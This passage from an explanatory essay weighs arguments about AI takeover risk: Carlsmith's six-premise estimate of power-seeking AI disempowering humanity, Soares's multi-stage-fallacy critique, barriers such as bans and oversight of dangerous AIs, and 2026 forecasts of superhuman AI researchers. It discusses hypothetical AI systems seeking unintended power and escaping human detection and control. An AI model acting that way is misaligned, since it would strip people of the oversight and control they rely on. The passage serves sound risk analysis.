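The aims could instead belong to the AI's owners. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho makes this case in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), which begins with a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt solves America's problems and ends up running the country. Carvalho suggests that the yogurt represents the small group of people who will own the AI, rather than the AI itself, as most viewers assume. He asks who will control those owners.

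Carvalho's mechanism resembles that of Kulveit and colleagues, except that some people end up dominant. Throughout history the rich and powerful have needed other people's labour, skill and military service. If AI and robots supplied all three, an elite would have little reason to pay for public education or a basic income. A few companies might control so much of the world's thinking work that they could go on strike against a whole country by cutting off its access. People who could no longer compete might also stop learning difficult skills, making them even more dependent on the machines. Carvalho compares the worst outcome to what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

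He presents this as an unlikely extreme, and parts of it could easily fail. The power of the leading companies depends on others being unable to catch up cheaply. Owners would also have to get along with each other, and they would need many workers, who could strike, until robots could keep the power stations running. Still, the scenario doesn't require a machine to disobey, and an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted would make it easier.

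In machines, having goals and changing the world can occur separately, though they went together in human history. The agent that collected keys had a goal nobody gave it but changed nothing outside a maze, while the printing press helped to split the western Church without having any goals. People could therefore lose control of their future even if Jaeger is right that no algorithm ever wants anything. An AI-built world of new cities and industries also wouldn't show that machines had become independent agents, because their owners might be assigning the tasks and keeping the work on course, like Byrnes's angels.

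Gradual disempowerment differs from the other cases because it doesn't require an AI with a plan. An insurer, for example, might replace its claims staff with AI only to keep its customers. In this respect it resembles how humans changed the planet without planning to.

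## Which premises must each side accept, and how likely do they make the outcome?

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tries to estimate how likely it is that AI systems will seek power nobody meant them to have and that people will permanently lose control to them by 2070. This is a narrower danger than gradual disempowerment. The report divides it into six premises and gives each a probability.

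1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outdo the best people at work that brings power, such as science or military strategy. These systems will also make plans and understand how power over people would affect those plans (65 per cent).
2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would seek it but still look worth using (40 per cent).
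4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had (95 per cent).

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 per cent.

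Carlsmith estimated each probability on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true. His 40 per cent for the loss of human power is the chance that this will happen if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, so it is much higher than his overall estimate that AI will disempower humanity. Multiplying probabilities that ignore the earlier premises can give a result that is far too small. Suppose it rains one day in ten, the street is wet one day in eight, and the street is always wet when it rains. Rain and a wet street then coincide one day in ten, but multiplying the two frequencies gives one day in eighty.

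His lower numbers reflect his view that training hard against any power-seeking that testers can observe might do much to prevent it, and that ordinary testing would expose many faulty systems before anyone released them. He also expects smaller failures to serve as warnings. A disaster costing a trillion dollars, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of ending human control.

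Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He was unsure of his original estimate, which varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and between about 1 and 40 per cent when he tried low and high values for the premises. He warned that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

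His figure also leaves out several ways of losing control, including AI that gives the wrong people power and the "accumulative" route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), in which many smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock causes them to collapse. The figure therefore excludes most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Which premises move the result

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, reviewed Carlsmith's report and thought its estimate of 5 per cent was much too low. His own quick estimates for the premises, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, come to 69 per cent. The table compares them with Carlsmith's and with those of an imaginary sceptic who agrees with Carlsmith about the technology and the incentives but expects AI to be fairly easy to control. Two columns each show what Carlsmith's total would be if he changed his estimate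 for only one premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith's total with Soares's value | Sceptic | Carlsmith's total with the sceptic's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible | 65% | 85% | 6.7% | 65% | 5.1% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 6.4% | 80% | 5.1% |
| Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 11.6% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Power-seeking does great damage | 65% | 95% | 7.5% | 30% | 2.4% |
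| It grows until humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 12.2% | 10% | 1.3% |
| The loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 5.4% | 95% | 5.1% |
| All six | 5.1% | 69% | | 0.15% | |

The result depends most on how hard it is to build safe systems and on whether serious trouble would grow into a complete loss of human power. Using Soares's probabilities for these two premises alone would raise Carlsmith's total to 27 per cent.

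Soares thinks very few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. He thinks AI could progress through that range in a weekend, in which case there would be no warning. He doubts that people would heed one anyway. Covid-19 cost trillions of dollars, yet he expected that governments would not even ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he pointed out that much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had changed how people treated nuclear power. If an AI tried to kill everyone and killed 50 million, he would expect research bans and perhaps threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough to prompt a serious response, but thought it too specific an outcome to be likely.

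They also differ on how much developers would learn before AI could take over. Carlsmith expects developers to have years to work with systems advanced enough to reveal the real problems but not yet able to take over. Soares expects them to have much less time, and would give humanity far better odds if AGI came after 2070.

### Whether many steps make a claim look unlikely

Soares also objects to the method because people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they tend to put every step near a half. A claim with *n* steps then comes out at roughly 1 in 2^*n*, whatever it is about. That is 12.5 per cent for three steps and 1.6 per cent for six, with Carlsmith's 5 per cent in between. Soares calls this the "multi-stage fallacy". His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him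 about a 2 per cent chance, though Trump went on to win.

The error comes from not raising the probability of each later premise enough when assuming the earlier ones are true. Suppose AI is equally likely to be treacherous or forgiving. The premises are that safe systems are hard to build, that AI does great damage and that humanity loses power. Each has a 90 per cent chance of being true if AI is treacherous and a 10 per cent chance if it is forgiving. Someone who doesn't know which it is will give each premise 50 per cent, and multiplying these gives 12.5 per cent. The right answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5 per cent. Learning that safe systems are hard to build is strong evidence that AI is treacherous, so it should raise the probability of great damage to 82 per cent. Learning that the damage has happened too should raise the probability that humanity loses power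 to 89 per cent.

Carlsmith knew about this danger and added a version with only three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. Their product is also about 5 per cent, but he tried to keep the versions consistent, so the agreement is weak evidence. Soares got 77 per cent from the three premises and 69 per cent from the six, and took the drop as a sign that he had made the same mistake himself.

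Carlsmith's main reply is that some claims do have many parts. For example, nobody should think it likely that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thinks that if one underlying fact would make several premises true, a good argument should make that fact a premise. He also sees little connection between how hard AI is to align and how soon it arrives.

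Soares then multiplied probabilities in the same way for survival. If humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community, and these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, its chance of survival is only 22.5 per cent. Soares offered these numbers as an illustration, not as his own estimates. Carlsmith answered that people might survive even if not all three conditions hold, since an easy problem might take less than 20 years to solve. That is correct, but it also applies to his own list, because catastrophe could occur even if not all six of his premises are true. He thinks this possibility adds only a percentage point or two to the probability of catastrophe.

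The number of steps is a good objection only if the later probabilities don't fully account for the earlier steps. Carlsmith told Soares he was thinking of raising his figure for the loss of human power for this reason.

### Which barrier would save humanity?

A sceptic can answer Carlsmith by looking for one weak premise. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne require more of the sceptic in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They start from the claim that AI will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity, and ask what would prevent it. They find four barriers: the science may prove too hard, governments may ban the research, powerful AIs may have no wish to destroy people, or people may be able to detect and disable those that do.

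Even if superintelligence proves impossible, millions of human-level AIs in charge of factories and weapons might still be dangerous. A ban would need agreement among rivals who could each gain by breaking it. An accident might bring them to agree, but cars kill over a million people a year and are not banned. If an accident would lead to a ban, safety researchers who prevent a small disaster might also prevent the ban.

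The barrier based on what AIs want could hold even if an AI ignored people altogether, since they would survive. But companies want AI workers that advance their interests against other firms', and nearly any AI will need electricity that people also need. If an AI harmlessly left for outer space, its makers would build another that they could use.

Detecting and disabling dangerous AIs is hard mainly because this oversight has to keep working, and Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years. If oversight has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously in any year, it has about a 96 per cent chance of lasting from now until 2070, but a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues also question whether people could deter hostile AIs instead, because deterrence may not work on something vastly more powerful, and even states might cause a catastrophe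 despite deterrence over so long a time.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four barriers fail, so the risk is the product of their failure rates, each conditional on the earlier failures. If every barrier has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the risk is one in 10,000. At 50 per cent it is 6.25 per cent, and at 10 per cent it is about 66 per cent. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that scientific obstacles or a ban will stop powerful AI must also be 75 per cent sure that, if both fail, at least one of the other two barriers will hold, to put the risk at 5 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a sceptic needs quite strong confidence in particular barriers.

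This is a fair demand, but the calculation can mislead in the same way as Carlsmith's. If four barriers each have a 50 per cent chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 16. Listing more barriers would have made everyone look safer. The barriers could also fail together, because a race intense enough to defeat a ban would leave less time to build good oversight.

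A sceptic can also reject the starting point, that powerful AI will destroy people unless something stops it. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that AIs would seek so much power, and could express this by giving a high probability to the barrier based on what AIs want. If that barrier has a 95 per cent chance of holding and each of the others has a 50 per cent chance, the risk of destruction is about 0.6 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues also count people as survivors if AIs govern them but leave them free in private life. Humanity could therefore survive and still be disempowered, so confidence in survival isn't enough to reject the argument from human achievement.

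### What each side has to hold

The believer in the table accepts the whole argument from human achievement, including machines with goals of their own.

| A believer must hold all of these | A sceptic must hold at least one of these firmly |
|---|---|
| Engineers can build machines with the abilities that let people reshape the world | They can't, or won't within the period in question |
| Training will give some of these machines unintended goals that last and reach far beyond one task | Unintended goals will stay small or brief, or developers will find and remove them |
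| Those goals will lead the machines to take power, or resources people need | The machines will want too little, or care too much about people, to do this |
| Large numbers of them can run long projects without direction and get the physical work done | They will lose their way on long projects, or depend on people who can refuse to help |
| Human resistance will fail or never form | People will ban the machines, control them, or defend themselves with AI of their own |

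A sceptic who gives every row on the left even odds, each conditional on the ones above, gets a 3 per cent chance of the outcome, which makes it unlikely but does not rule it out. A sceptic who is 99 per cent sure that one row is false must put the chance at 1 per cent or less, even if every other row is certain. Someone who fears gradual disempowerment can drop the rows about unintended goals, because the owners' goals would be enough to produce the outcome, but must then hold that people will keep handing work over to AI even when they can foresee the result.

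A few objections, if correct, would rule out the outcome permanently. If Landgrebe and Smith were right that no computer can do what a brain does, better chips wouldn't help. Many other objections would only delay it. Byrnes, for example, believes language models will never become AGI but expects another method to succeed. Lee's doubts about robot hands are mostly about how many decades the work will take, although he allows some chance that it will never succeed. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would also only delay the outcome.

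Denials about human control fall somewhere in between. A ban excludes the outcome only while governments enforce it, and Cappelen and colleagues point out that none of their historical precedents has lasted close to a thousand years. Training one system well doesn't protect against a badly trained system from another company, unless well-behaved systems become strong enough to restrain the others. Thorstad's position would hold for longer if capable AIs nearly always came to care about people, because it wouldn't depend on every developer being careful. It could still fail if somebody deliberately built an AI to seek power. Delay is still valuable because it gives people time to strengthen the other barriers.

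The right-hand column leaves out the claim that machines aren't agents because they aren't alive. Carlsmith's premises require only functional agency, so that claim doesn't rule out the outcome unless not being alive also limits what machines can do. Jaeger's claim that algorithms can't cope with undefined problems would be such a limit, but it is a prediction about behaviour, so it belongs in the first row or the one about long projects.

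Some sceptics accept everything in the left-hand column and deny only that the result would be bad. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* calls them "Anthropociders". Thorstad, for example, mentions the view that wiser successors might replace humanity. These sceptics reject Carlsmith's premise about catastrophe but accept the prediction that machines will reshape the world.

### When the abilities might arrive

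In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both AI and human researchers. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

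The change rests mostly on METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of reaching that figure by November had been less than 4 per cent.

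They then extended several trends, most of which pointed to dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods use the same METR estimate or Anthropic's own figures. They published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, but they think errors are very unlikely to change the broad conclusion.

The METR estimate also has weaknesses. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that it comes from an index of test scores, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. The 95 per cent interval for the new pace is 1.5 to 2.8 times the old one, and different assumptions about how hard the tests are give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.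 Most of the tests also have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, the kind of task AI agents do best.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, takes the report very seriously in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She also calculates, in what she calls a naive extrapolation, that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration simply compounded.

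The forecasts have moved a lot in one year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then reported little change in August, less than three months before the large change in November. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a date that moves this much after one report could easily move again.

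Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo later that month, expects a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in ability as AI improves AI) will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He has long argued that AI research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on clever researchers, so a shortage of computing power would soon hold back automated researchers. He also expects automating the whole economy to require extensive practical experience and physical investment. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

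Other researchers have suggested further reasons for delay. In a discussion that 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman guessed that AI would surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three or four years. Asked what might prevent an explosion by 2036, he suggested that models would keep impressing people at first and then disappointing them with poor judgement. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, thought AI might excel at every test and still struggle in the real world. He added that AI could improve itself indefinitely only if it could repeatedly choose a goal, pursue it and judge the result without going off course.

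Erdil's and Kokotajlo's dates both fall long before 2070, so their disagreement hardly affects Carlsmith's premise that such systems will become possible. If that premise and the one about incentives were certain, his other numbers would give

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099, or about 10 per cent.

The dates matter more for their effect on the remaining premises, because AI that arrives in 2040 rather than 2027 leaves thirteen more years to learn how to control it. Soares's values for those premises give 81 per cent. Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center, comes between the two. Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's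 view as a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well AIs that greatly outnumbered and outthought people would treat them, and about how reassuring it is that most of today's AIs seem nice.
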